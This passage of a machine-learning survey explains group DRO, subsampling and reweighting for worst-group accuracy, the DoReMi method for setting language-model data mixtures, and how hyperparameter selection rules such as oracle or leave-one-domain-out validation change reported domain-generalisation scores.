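*Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* estimates a probability for each candidate set of invariant features. With few environments, the user can see from these probabilities that several sets remain plausible, whereas IRM returns a single predictor without indicating this uncertainty.

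Gu and colleagues proposed an estimator that, under additional assumptions, avoids the NP-hard search for an invariant predictor. It penalises variables more heavily if their relation to the label differs between environments. Raising the penalty gradually moves the solution from pooled regression towards the causal solution, so a user who expects only mild shifts can choose an intermediate penalty.

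Both methods work with measured variables, so using them on photographs would first require a network to extract suitable features. The original IRM is still a common baseline for image networks in 2026, for example in Zhou and colleagues' experiments on Waterbirds.

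## Training on labelled groups

Group labels let a training method directly target accuracy on the worst-performing group. The best-known method is group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which shifts weight during training towards the groups with the highest loss. A simpler alternative is data balancing, which makes all groups count equally from the start. The two reach similar worst-group accuracy on most standard benchmarks. Both usually beat pooled training, but the size of the gain depends heavily on how well the pooled model is tuned.

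### How group DRO works

Group DRO minimises the highest average loss on any listed group. Sagawa and colleagues rewrite this maximum as a weighted sum:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{q} \; \sum_{g} q_g \hat R_g(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\hat R_g$ is the average training loss in group $g$, and the weights $q_g$ are non-negative and add up to 1. A weighted average is largest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss, so the two forms are equivalent. The advantage of the weighted form is that training can change the weights gradually. With a batch of examples from all the groups, one step goes as follows:

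1. Compute the average loss $\ell_g$ of each group in the batch.
2. Multiply each group's weight by $e^{\eta \ell_g}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Change the model's parameters to reduce the weighted loss.

Suppose training on Waterbirds starts with a weight of 0.25 for each group, the step size is 0.1, and the four losses are those in this table:

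| Group | Share of data | Loss | $e^{0.1 \times \text{loss}}$ | Weight after one step | After ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 73.0% | 0.1 | 1.010 | 0.232 | 0.092 |
| Landbirds on water | 3.8% | 0.8 | 1.083 | 0.249 | 0.184 |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 2.0 | 1.221 | 0.281 | 0.612 |
| Waterbirds on water | 22.0% | 0.3 | 1.030 | 0.237 | 0.112 |

The last column assumes that the losses stay the same for ten steps. In a real run, the loss on waterbirds on land would fall as that group's weight rose, and the weights would settle once no group's loss was much higher than the others'. In pooled training, each group's weight is its share of the data, so waterbirds on land would keep a weight of 0.012 however high their loss was.

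Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which put all the weight on the worst group at every step, was unstable. For convex losses, they prove that their version, which shifts the weight gradually, approaches the lowest possible worst-group loss at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps. It takes less than 5% longer to run than pooled training, so nearly all of the extra cost of group DRO comes from the labels.

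### Why a perfect fit defeats the objective

Like the penalties of IRMv1 and V-REx, group DRO stops working when a network fits every training example, because every group's loss is then zero and changing the group weights has no effect. The objective has the same value for a network that has learned to recognise birds as for one that relies on the background and has memorised the 240 training images where the background is misleading, even though the two perform differently on new images.

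Sagawa and colleagues showed how much this matters by training with three levels of regularisation, which is anything that keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. The standard setting used a small penalty on large weights and trained for 300 passes through the data (epochs) on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA. The second setting made the penalty 10,000 times as large on Waterbirds and 1,000 times as large on CelebA. The third kept the small penalty but stopped after one epoch. The worst-group test accuracies were:

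| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds, pooled | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, pooled | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard regularisation | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Large weight penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 |

With standard regularisation, pooled training and group DRO both classified nearly every training image correctly, and group DRO did no better than pooled training on CelebA. With stronger regularisation, the network cannot fit every image, so the objective determines which groups the remaining errors fall on. Under pooled training they fall on the rare groups, because errors there add little to the average loss. After one epoch on Waterbirds, the pooled model classified only 7.1% of its worst training group correctly, compared with 74.2% for group DRO.

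The 17-point gain on Waterbirds with standard regularisation doesn't quite fit this explanation, since both models had perfect training accuracy there. The group weights probably still mattered early in training, before the losses vanished, and so influenced which of the many perfect fits the network ended up with.

Group DRO also lowers average accuracy somewhat. With early stopping, its average accuracy was 93.2% on Waterbirds and 91.8% on CelebA, compared with 97.3% and 94.8% for pooled training with standard regularisation.

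### The adjustment for small groups

Even a well-regularised network overfits small groups more than large ones. In the Waterbirds model with the large weight penalty, accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, but only 1.0 point lower on the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add a term to each group's loss that depends on its size $n_g$:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \left\{ \hat R_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}$$

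The user chooses the constant $C$ with a validation set. On Waterbirds the best value was 2, which adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. If the training losses of these two groups were 0.10 and 0.30, the adjusted values would be 0.37 and 0.33. Training would then concentrate on the waterbirds on land, whose test loss is probably higher even though their training loss is lower.

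The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. Average accuracy fell by 2.9 points on Waterbirds and by almost nothing on CelebA. With $C$ set to 4, the adjustment overcompensated, and the model performed worse on the large groups.

### Group labels that are only roughly right

Group DRO can tolerate some mistakes about which attribute matters. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with a label for whether the person is wearing lipstick, and they added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses and smiling. Five attributes and two classes make 64 groups. The model still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% using the gender label and 37.8% for pooled training with the same weight penalty. This is encouraging for a team that suspects several attributes but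 can't tell which one causes the failures. However, wearing lipstick is closely correlated with gender in these photographs, and the experiment doesn't show what happens if none of the labelled attributes is related to the one causing the failures.

### Data balancing

Subsampling discards examples at random until every group is as small as the smallest one. On the four standard datasets this removes most of the data:

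| Dataset | Groups × smallest group | Examples kept | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4 × 56 | 224 of 4,795 | 4.7% |
| CelebA | 4 × 1,387 | 5,548 of 162,770 | 3.4% |
| MultiNLI | 6 × 1,521 | 9,126 of 206,175 | 4.4% |
| CivilComments | 4 × 12,731 | 50,924 of 269,038 | 18.9% |

Reweighting keeps all the data but changes how often training draws each example, so that every group appears equally often. On Waterbirds, each waterbird on land comes up about 21 times per epoch, while a typical landbird on land comes up about once in three epochs. With either method, the background no longer predicts the class. Both also have versions that balance only the classes and so need no group labels.

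*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation of why discarding 95% of the data could help linear classifiers that fit the training data perfectly. These classifiers tend towards the boundary with the widest margin, which lies halfway between the closest examples of the two classes. A large class has more extreme examples than a small one, and these push the boundary towards the small class.

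For example, suppose a single feature has mean −4 in one class and +4 in the other, with variance 1 in both. Among 10,000 examples of the first class, the highest value is typically about 3.85 above the class mean. Among 100 examples of the second, the lowest is about 2.51 below the class mean. The boundary therefore falls at about 0.67 instead of 0, and the error rate on the small class is about 0.04% instead of 0.003%. Cutting the large class to 100 examples moves the boundary back to about 0. When the groups are unequal, the boundary tilts instead of shifting, but subsampling helps for the same reason. Subsampling makes no difference if the feature has sharp limits, as in a uniform distribution, because the extremes of both classes then lie close to those limits.

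Reweighting wouldn't help in this example, because the widest-margin boundary depends only on the examples nearest to it, and sampling those examples more often doesn't change where they are. Idrissi and colleagues found a similar pattern in deep networks. When they considered only weakly regularised models, average worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for group reweighting and 10.3 for group DRO, but only 1.5 for group subsampling.

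They also point out that reweighting with early stopping resembles subsampling. Their best group-reweighted model on Waterbirds trained for only three epochs. By then it would have been trained on every image of a waterbird on land many times, but on only about 64% of the images of landbirds on land.

### How the methods compare

Idrissi and colleagues compared these methods on all four datasets. For each method and dataset they tried 50 random combinations of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate and batch size), and they ran each combination five times. They selected the best combination and epoch by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. The results were:

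| Worst-group accuracy (%) | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 | 39 |
| Class subsampling | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 | 19 |
| Class reweighting | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 | 39 |
| Group reweighting | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 | 33 |
| Group subsampling | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 | 5 |
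| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 | 39 |

Group DRO has the best average, but only because of MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, group subsampling averages 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%, and the differences among the three methods that train with group labels are within random variation. Subsampling is about seven times faster than group DRO, so it is the natural method to try first.

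The table also shows roughly how much group labels in the training set help. Class reweighting, which doesn't use them, averages 76.2%. Group subsampling averages 2.6 points more, and group DRO 4.3 points more. On CelebA, group DRO beats class reweighting by 4.0 points. Labelling CelebA's training set by hand would cost about $24,000 at the $0.15 per image assumed earlier.

Group labels made tuning easier too. On CivilComments, the five best settings for group reweighting scored between 71.4% and 72.0%. The five best for class reweighting ranged from 52.6% to 68.3%, so a team that tried fewer settings could easily have ended up with a much worse model.

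### The MultiNLI exception

On MultiNLI, where the task is to decide how two sentences relate, group DRO reached 78.0% and the next best method, group reweighting, reached 69.6%. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that group DRO did better because the spurious attribute is mild. Only about 7% of the training examples have one of the listed negation words in the second sentence, so a network has to learn other features anyway. Balancing is drastic for such a weak correlation, because subsampling discards 96% of the data and reweighting with early stopping has a similar effect. Group DRO adjusts its weights to the losses, so it can correct the problem without discarding so much data.

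This explanation is a conjecture, but Sagawa and colleagues had already found the same pattern. On MultiNLI, group reweighting scored 64.8%, pooled training 66.4% and group DRO 77.7%. The reweighted model had very low training accuracy on some groups, which suggests that equal weights put too much emphasis on rare groups.

For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that some fixed set of weights always gives the same model as group DRO, but finding those weights requires solving the group DRO problem first. For neural networks, there may be no such weights. They give an example with two data points where the group DRO solution has a loss of at most 0.6 on both. Minimising any weighted average of the two losses gives a different solution, which does well on one point but has a loss of 1.0 on the other.

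### Two scores for pooled training on Waterbirds

Pooled training on Waterbirds reached a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% in the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues and 85.5% in those of Idrissi and colleagues. Both groups used the same type of network but very different training settings. Sagawa and colleagues trained one standard configuration for 300 epochs in batches of 128 images, while Idrissi and colleagues reported the best of 50 configurations, which used batches of four.

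Tuning by itself seems to explain only a small part of the gap. When Sagawa and colleagues searched over weight penalties and chose the best epoch, still with batches of 128, pooled training reached 63.7%. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried 16 random configurations with batches of 64 to 128 and got 69.1%. Batch size is therefore the most likely reason for the rest of the gap. Small batches make each training step noisier, which can act as regularisation, and the best pooled runs of Idrissi and colleagues on Waterbirds all used small batches. But none of these three studies varied batch size alone.

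Batch size can't be the only cause, because the gap is even larger on CelebA, at 41.1% against 79.7%, and Idrissi and colleagues' best configuration there also used batches of 128.

The measured benefit of group labels depends largely on the baseline. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO beat tuned pooled training by 27.7 points (91.4% against 63.7%), while Idrissi and colleagues found a lead of 1.6 points (87.1% against 85.5%). A team that uses an untuned pooled model as its baseline will probably overestimate the benefit.

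### SubpopBench

Yang and colleagues ran a much broader comparison, SubpopBench, training more than 10,000 models to test 20 algorithms on 12 datasets, including chest X-rays and clinical notes. In one part, every method had group labels for the training data, and the researchers selected models by worst-group accuracy on the test set. The scores from this part are therefore closer to each method's best possible performance than to what a user would get.

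The published averages need correcting. For three of the twelve datasets, the summary doesn't match the worst-group accuracies in the detailed results. For pooled training on clinical notes, for example, the summary has 83.1% and the detailed results 18.7%. Averaging the detailed results over all twelve datasets gives the right-hand column:

| Average worst-group accuracy (%) | Published | From the detailed results |
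|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 62.0 | 50.8 |
| IRM | 60.8 | 50.9 |
| Group resampling | 69.8 | 62.0 |
| Group reweighting | 70.8 | 63.5 |
| Group DRO | 69.6 | 63.9 |

The correction increases the advantage of the group methods over pooled training from about 8 points to about 12. It also puts group DRO ahead of group reweighting, but by far too little to matter. IRM also had labels for the training data but did no better than pooled training.

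Group labels in the training set made a large difference on Waterbirds. Reweighting scored 86.9% when it could balance the groups and 72.5% when it could balance only the classes, although the validation set still had group labels. This 14.4-point drop is much bigger than in the experiments of Idrissi and colleagues, where class reweighting scored 1.5 points below group reweighting. Part of the drop may come from selecting the 86.9% model on test data, and the narrower range of batch sizes could also have left more room for the labels to help.

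The gains also depend on what is wrong with the data. Yang and colleagues found consistent improvements over pooled training when an attribute was spuriously correlated with the class or when the classes were unbalanced. The methods helped little when an attribute was rare, and not at all when the test data contained groups that were missing from training. Group DRO, for example, can't raise the weight of a group with no training examples. On NICO++, an image collection where some combinations of object and setting have no training examples, pooled training scored 37.6% and group DRO 37.8%.

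Yang and colleagues split each network into a feature extractor and a final classifier, then balanced the training data for only one of them to see which part benefits. Balancing the classifier's data raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on datasets with spurious correlations and by 11.9 on those with unbalanced classes. Balancing the feature extractor's data slightly lowered it on both kinds of dataset. On datasets with a rare attribute, only balancing the feature extractor's data helped, by 1.1 points. So with a spurious correlation, a network trained on pooled data seems to learn the right features but combine them badly, which is why methods that retrain only the last layer can work.

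Raising worst-group accuracy can lower precision, the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct. On the CheXpert chest X-rays, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 50.2% to 74.5%, but average accuracy fell from 86.9% to 78.9%, and the lowest precision for any class fell from 37.6% to 28.3%. In a diagnostic tool, lower precision could mean many more false alarms.

### When class balancing fails

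Class balancing is the obvious fallback for a team that can't afford group labels, but it can fail. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained image and language networks until they fitted the training data almost perfectly. On CelebA and CivilComments, class reweighting gave good worst-group accuracy at first, but accuracy on that group later fell to about the level of training without balancing. The researchers think the networks overfitted the rare group within the rare class. On CelebA, class reweighting draws each photograph of a blond person 5.7 times as often as each photograph of anyone else, so a long run repeats the 1,387 photographs of blond men many times. Stopping training at the right moment seems to prevent the collapse, but finding that moment requires a good validation measure.

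Class subsampling has a different weakness because it can shrink a rare group within the larger class. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 3.3 to 1 in the Waterbirds training set, so balancing the classes cuts the landbirds on water from 184 to about 56, and this lowered worst-group accuracy. Subsampling improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA, where the larger class, people who aren't blond, contains similar numbers of women and men. It keeps all the blond men and raises their share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%.

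Idrissi and colleagues advised against class subsampling altogether, but LaBonte and colleagues recommend it unless the larger class contains a small group. Their rule fits Waterbirds and CelebA, but it doesn't explain why class subsampling scored only 51.2% on CivilComments in the earlier experiments, since neither group of non-toxic comments is small.

LaBonte and colleagues also propose combining subsampling with reweighting. They discard part of the larger class, for example until it is twice the size of the smaller one, then reweight to correct the remaining imbalance. This beat either method alone on Waterbirds and CivilComments, with worst-group accuracies of 81.1% and 77.6%. On CelebA, subsampling alone was the best of their methods, at 74.1%.

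Across pretrained networks with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters, worst-group accuracy generally rose with size when the researchers used a suitable balancing method, but stayed flat or fell when they didn't. All of these networks are tiny by 2026 standards, so it is unclear how far the trend continues.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers report higher scores than group DRO's, but their comparisons are not always fair to it. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses group labels to control a network's features directly. Its method, SCER, computes the average feature vector of each group. The difference between the averages for waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water gives the direction that represents the background, and the difference between waterbirds and landbirds on the same background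 gives the direction that represents the bird. SCER adds a term to a worst-group loss that penalises the classifier for relying on the background direction and rewards it for relying on the bird direction.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift (cats and dogs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 69.1 | 62.6 | 82.6 |
| Group resampling | 77.7 | 87.4 | 85.6 |
| Group DRO | 78.6 | 89.0 | 85.6 |
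| SCER | 91.2 | 91.4 | 86.7 |

Park and colleagues took the first three rows from SubpopBench and did not rerun those methods. Most of SCER's apparent 12.6-point lead over group DRO on Waterbirds comes from a weak baseline. Sagawa and colleagues had already reached 91.4% on Waterbirds in 2019, using group DRO with a tuned weight penalty and the adjustment for small groups. They also reached 88.9% on CelebA, so SCER may have a real advantage of two or three points there.

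Other recent work tries to do without group labels in the training set. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) infers environments from the network's features and uses group labels only in the validation set. The paper reports an average worst-group accuracy of 87.0%, against 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to labels. The earlier methods' scores come from previous publications that used different training and tuning procedures, so the 3.1-point lead is somewhat uncertain.

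### Setting the data mixture for language models

Language model developers train on text from many sources and have to decide how much of each to use. For example, the Pile, a large public collection, is 24% web pages, 9% Wikipedia and 4% code from GitHub. *DoReMi* (2023) introduced a way to set these proportions with group DRO. It treats each source as a group, so the group labels come with the data.

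The procedure trains two small models before the large one:

1. Train a small reference model on the sources in their original proportions.
2. Train a second small model with group DRO, which raises the weight of the sources where this model does worst relative to the reference model.
3. Use the resulting weights as the proportions of the sources when training the large model.

Step 2 uses the excess loss, which is the small model's loss minus the reference model's loss on the same source. Some kinds of text are inherently harder to predict, and ordinary group DRO would give them more weight even if there was nothing left to learn from them. Suppose the small model's losses on two sources are 3.0 and 2.0, and the reference model's are 2.95 and 1.6. Ordinary group DRO would raise the weight of the first source because its loss is higher. *DoReMi* would raise the weight of the second because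 its excess loss is 0.4, compared with 0.05 for the first.

Developers can also use group DRO to choose how much of each group to include in a large model's training data. They train a small model with group DRO, then discard it and use only the group weights to set the proportions. On The Pile, the new proportions raised the large model's average accuracy by 6.5 percentage points on tasks where it saw one worked example first. The model also reached the accuracy of ordinary training 2.6 times faster. Training this small model and another one took 8% of the computation needed for the large model, so matching ordinary training took a little under half of ordinary training's computation in total. The 2023 comparison was with The Pile's original proportions, and a collection whose developers had already tuned the mixture would probably benefit less.

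## Choosing hyperparameters when the test distribution is unseen

Every training method leaves the user to choose some hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, the penalty weight and when to stop training. Users normally train several models and keep the one that is most accurate on a validation set from the same distribution as the test data. Domain generalisation offers no such set, so researchers must use other data to select a model. That data often comes with environment labels, group labels or even labels from the test environment, including when the training method needs none. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) points out that some papers don't report how they chose their hyperparameters.

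### Three selection rules

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that any selection rule assumes something about how the test environment relates to the training environments, so a method without a rule is incomplete. They formalise three rules. Suppose a dataset has four domains, A to D, where D is the hidden test domain, and a team wants to try 20 hyperparameter combinations.

1. **Pooled validation.** The team holds back 20% of the examples from each of A, B and C, trains one model per combination on the rest, and keeps the model with the highest accuracy on all the held-back examples together. This takes 20 training runs. It assumes that D resembles A, B and C.
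2. **Leave-one-domain-out.** For each combination, the team trains three models, each without one of the three training domains, and measures each model on the domain it missed. It then retrains the combination with the best average on all three domains. This takes 20 × 3 + 1 = 61 runs. It assumes that all four domains are random draws from one population of domains.
3. **Oracle selection.** The team trains one model per combination on A, B and C, and keeps the one with the highest accuracy on labelled examples from D. This takes 20 runs. It needs no assumption about D, because it uses data from D.

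With $E$ training environments, leave-one-domain-out chooses the combination

$$\hat h = \arg\max_h \; \frac{1}{E} \sum_{e=1}^{E} \text{Acc}^e\big(f_h^{-e}\big)$$

where $f_h^{-e}$ is the model trained with hyperparameters $h$ on every training environment except $e$.

A benchmark that uses each of four domains in turn as the test domain needs 244 runs for leave-one-domain-out cross-validation and 80 for each of the other two selection methods. Reusing each model trained on two domains for a second test domain could reduce the 244 to 124. For example, a model trained on A and B can be scored on C when D is the test domain, and on D when C is the test domain.

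Pooled validation needs no environment labels beyond those the training method uses. Leave-one-domain-out validation always needs them, even when the model is trained on pooled data. It also tests each hyperparameter combination with one environment fewer than the final model will have, which is a drawback for methods that only work above a certain number of environments. A project with hundreds of environments can avoid most of the extra training runs by setting aside a fixed validation set of, say, 20 camera sites.

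Oracle selection needs labels from the environment that is supposed to be unseen. PACS has 9,991 images in four domains, so 20% of an average domain is about 500 images. Labelling them would cost $75 at the $0.15 per image assumed earlier. A company that can get 500 labelled images from a new site should probably do so, and could also train on them. But it would have to repeat this for every new site, which is what domain generalisation is meant to avoid.

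Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz check each combination only once, at the end of training, to limit how much information the oracle provides. They also tried limiting the number of labelled test images, but the results varied too much. The single check rules out early stopping, so oracle selection sometimes does worse than pooled validation. For example, CORAL scored 78.8% on VLCS with pooled validation and 77.7% with the oracle.

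### How much the rule changes the scores

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz applied all three rules to seven image datasets in DomainBed, their test suite:

| Test accuracy (%) | Pooled validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training, average of seven datasets | 66.6 | 63.2 | 68.7 |
| IRM, average of seven datasets | 65.4 | 62.0 | 66.9 |
| Pooled training, Colored MNIST | 51.5 | 36.7 | 57.8 |
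| IRM, Colored MNIST | 52.0 | 40.3 | 67.7 |

Two datasets account for most of the variation in the average for pooled training. Switching from pooled validation to the oracle raises accuracy by 6.3 points on Colored MNIST and 6.9 on TerraIncognita, a set of camera-trap photographs, but by at most 1.2 on any other dataset. Switching from pooled validation to leave-one-domain-out lowers accuracy by 14.8 points on Colored MNIST, 4.7 on TerraIncognita, 2.5 on PACS, and less than a point elsewhere.

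The 6.9-point difference on TerraIncognita comes from selection, since the training method is the same. A paper that tuned its own method with the oracle and the baseline with pooled validation could therefore report a gain of that size even if its method were no better than the baseline.

Trying more hyperparameter combinations doesn't close the gap between oracle selection and pooled validation. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 100 combinations instead of 20 for pooled training on PACS, accuracy rose from 86.7% to 88.0% with the oracle but stayed at about 85% with pooled validation. Better models were among the candidates, but accuracy on the training domains didn't identify them.

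### Why validation favours colour on Colored MNIST

DomainBed uses each of the three Colored MNIST environments as the test environment once, so the averages above conceal very different results:

| Colour agrees with label in test environment | Method | Pooled validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Pooled training | 71.7 | 50.0 | 71.8 |
| 90% | IRM | 72.5 | 46.7 | 72.0 |
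| 80% | Pooled training | 72.9 | 50.1 | 72.9 |
| 80% | IRM | 73.3 | 51.2 | 72.5 |
| 10% | Pooled training | 10.0 | 10.0 | 28.7 |
| 10% | IRM | 10.2 | 23.1 | 58.5 |

IRM has a clear advantage only in the last row, and only with oracle selection. With pooled validation, both methods predict from colour and are right 10% of the time.

When the third environment is the test environment, the validation images come from the first two, where colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time on average and shape 75%. If the hyperparameters make IRM ignore colour, its validation accuracy is about 10 points lower than that of a model that follows colour, so pooled validation rejects them. The search covers penalty weights from 0.1 to 100,000, and at the low end IRM is practically the same as pooled training. Pooled validation therefore tends to select versions of IRM that still rely on colour, which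 IRM is meant to prevent. Choosing by the lower of the two environments' accuracies would not help, because a model that follows colour would still get 80%, compared with 75% for one that follows shape.

Leave-one-domain-out validation also fails here because each model is trained on a single environment. A model trained on either of the first two environments relies on colour and does well on the other, so the rule favours models that use colour, as pooled validation does.

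The scores near 50% in the other rows probably have a related cause. Suppose the environment with 90% agreement is held out for testing, leaving the 80% and 10% environments for training. A model trained only on the 80% environment predicts from colour and is right 10% of the time on the 10% environment. A model trained only on the 10% environment learns the reverse relationship and is right 20% of the time on the 80% environment. The average is 15%, whereas a network that has learned nothing gets 50%. The selection rule would therefore choose hyperparameters with which the network barely learns.

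IRM's 23.1% under this rule is not a strong result. It is the mean of three repeats with a standard error of 10.7 points, which is consistent with two repeats at 10% and one at about 50%, which is what guessing would give.

IRM reaches 58.5% with the oracle, which shows that it can find a much better predictor than pooled training can from the same training data. The fair comparison is with the 28.7% that pooled training reaches with the oracle, rather than the 10.0% it reaches under pooled validation.

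Pooled validation assumes that the test environment resembles the training environments, so it is poorly suited to IRM, which is meant for cases where it doesn't. But a user still needs some rule, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mention two further proposals. One is to choose the hyperparameters that work best across the domains of a different dataset, which assumes that the same settings suit both datasets. The other is to choose the model with the lowest value of the method's own objective, including its penalty. This could work for comparing checkpoints from one run, but not for choosing the penalty weight, because a weight of zero removes the penalty and usually gives the lowest total.

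### Group labels in the validation set

Methods for groups have the same problem. Idrissi and colleagues repeated their model selection using average validation accuracy, which needs no group labels, instead of worst-group accuracy. The table shows the worst-group accuracy on test data under both rules, averaged over their four datasets:

| Method | Group labels in training | Selected by worst-group accuracy | Selected by average accuracy | Drop |
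|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | No | 73.5 | 57.9 | 15.6 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 74.1 | 54.4 | 19.7 |
| Class subsampling | No | 69.6 | 45.2 | 24.4 |
| Class reweighting | No | 76.2 | 63.1 | 13.1 |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 78.4 | 61.2 | 17.2 |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 78.8 | 68.4 | 10.4 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5 | 65.6 | 14.9 |

Just Train Twice trains a model briefly, then trains a second one with extra copies of the examples the first got wrong. It needs no group labels for training, but it loses almost 20 points if the validation set has none either.

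Group labels seem to help more in the validation set than in the training set. Class reweighting reaches 76.2% with group labels only for validation, while group subsampling, the best method with group labels only for training, reaches 68.4%. For a large dataset, the validation set also takes far less work to label.

Average accuracy is a poor criterion for choosing hyperparameters because rare groups hardly affect it. Blond men make up 0.85% of the CelebA training set. In a validation set with the same proportions, raising accuracy on blond men from 40% to 90% would add only 0.43 points to average accuracy. A half-point drop in accuracy on people who aren't blond, who make up 85% of the data, would cancel that gain.

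Selecting by worst-group accuracy can also favour a model that was just lucky. In the earlier example with 100 blond men in the validation set, the standard error was 4 points. If 50 models were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest-scoring one would appear about 9 points better than it is. Models tested on the same images tend to make the same mistakes, so the overestimate is smaller in practice, but a team still needs separate test data to find out how good its chosen model is.

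Selection by worst-group accuracy was still common in 2025. Park and colleagues, who developed SCER, report that they chose the best checkpoint for every method this way. Their table of which methods use group labels lists pooled training as using none in either training or validation. The method doesn't require group labels, but the pooled model in their experiments still benefited from them when they chose its checkpoint.

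### Selecting without group labels

The simplest substitute is worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on the class where the model does worst. It requires only class labels, which every validation set already has. Yang and colleagues found it "surprisingly effective" in SubpopBench.

CelebA shows why choosing hyperparameters by worst-class accuracy can work. Blond men are 5.7% of the blond class, so raising accuracy on them from 40% to 90% adds 2.9 points to blond-class accuracy but only 0.43 points to average accuracy. As long as blond is the worst class, the improvement is much easier to see in worst-class accuracy than in average accuracy. The advantage is smaller when all classes are equally common. On MultiNLI, the rarest group makes up 2.2% of its class, so the same improvement would add only 1.1 points to that class's accuracy.

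Worst-class accuracy can still miss a serious failure. If one model is right for 95% of blond women and 60% of blond men, and another is right for 93% of both, each is right for 93.0% of blond people overall. The criterion therefore ranks them equally, although their accuracies on blond men differ by 33 points. On Colored MNIST, it would favour a model that uses colour over one that uses shape, because both classes are equally common and colour is the better predictor of each.

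Another approach is to infer groups from models' behaviour and select hyperparameters by accuracy on the worst inferred group. XRM, for instance, trains two networks on different halves of the data and uses their mistakes on each other's half to divide the examples into groups. It can also group validation data. Wang and colleagues' ProME paper lists XRM followed by group DRO as using no group labels, with an average worst-group accuracy of 83.1% on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments.

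Pooled training scores 59.1% in the same table, but the 24-point difference probably exaggerates what XRM adds. The scores come from separate publications, and that pooled model was selected without group labels. When Idrissi and colleagues used group labels for selection, pooled training averaged 75.5% on these datasets. XRM's score is still impressive for a method without group labels.

No criterion computed from pooled validation data can work in every case. Lin and colleagues give an example of two processes that produce identical pooled data. Any such score is the same under both, so a rule that always keeps the model with the best score picks the wrong one in at least one of them. Worst-class accuracy works when the rare group belongs to a rare class, and XRM works when the networks' mistakes reveal the spurious feature. A team has to judge from its knowledge of the data whether either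 condition is likely to hold.

### Ranking models after refitting the last layer

ProME's selection rule uses the group labels in the validation set. Ranking networks by their current accuracy can discard one with good features but a badly fitted last layer, so Wang and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Save the network at several fixed points during training, along with the checkpoint that has the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set.
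2. Freeze each saved network and fit a new last layer on the validation data, giving every group equal weight.
3. Keep the combination of network and new last layer with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation data.

On CelebA, refitting a single saved network gave a worst-group accuracy of 86.9%. Choosing among several refitted networks gave 89.3% when they were saved at fixed points and 89.9% when they were saved at random points. So having several candidates helped, but their spacing didn't seem to matter.

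Refitting also makes the choice less important. On Waterbirds, four variants of the training procedure differed by 12.2 points before refitting and by 1.25 points afterwards. The initially worst variant, at 69%, finished slightly ahead of one that had scored 79%, though the final difference is well within the noise.

One weakness is that step 3 scores each last layer on the same data that step 2 used to fit it. Waterbirds has 1,199 validation images, and a ResNet-50 computes 2,048 features for each, so a weakly regularised last layer could fit all the images perfectly. Wang and colleagues choose the regularisation strength by cross-validation, which reduces this problem, but ranking the networks on separate data would be safer.

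The rule also uses validation labels for training, because they determine the weights of the last layer. This is common. Of the 14 methods that Wang and colleagues compare, 12 use group labels in the validation set, and six of those also use them to fit part of the model.

### How to spot hidden use of labels

A reviewer, or a practitioner deciding whether a published method suits a project without labels, can check the following:

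1. **List every choice that depended on a score.** This includes the penalty weight, the number of training epochs, the checkpoint and any choice between variants of the method. For each, find out which data and which measure the researchers used. The phrase "no group labels during training" doesn't cover any of these choices.

2. **Compare the validation set with the training set.** If rare groups are much more common in validation, somebody used attribute labels to put it together. Park and colleagues trained on a version of Colored MNIST where colour agreed with the label at least 80% of the time, but in their validation set it agreed only half the time. A model that follows colour scores 50% on such a set, so even average accuracy would reveal the problem. Waterbirds has a balanced validation set as well.

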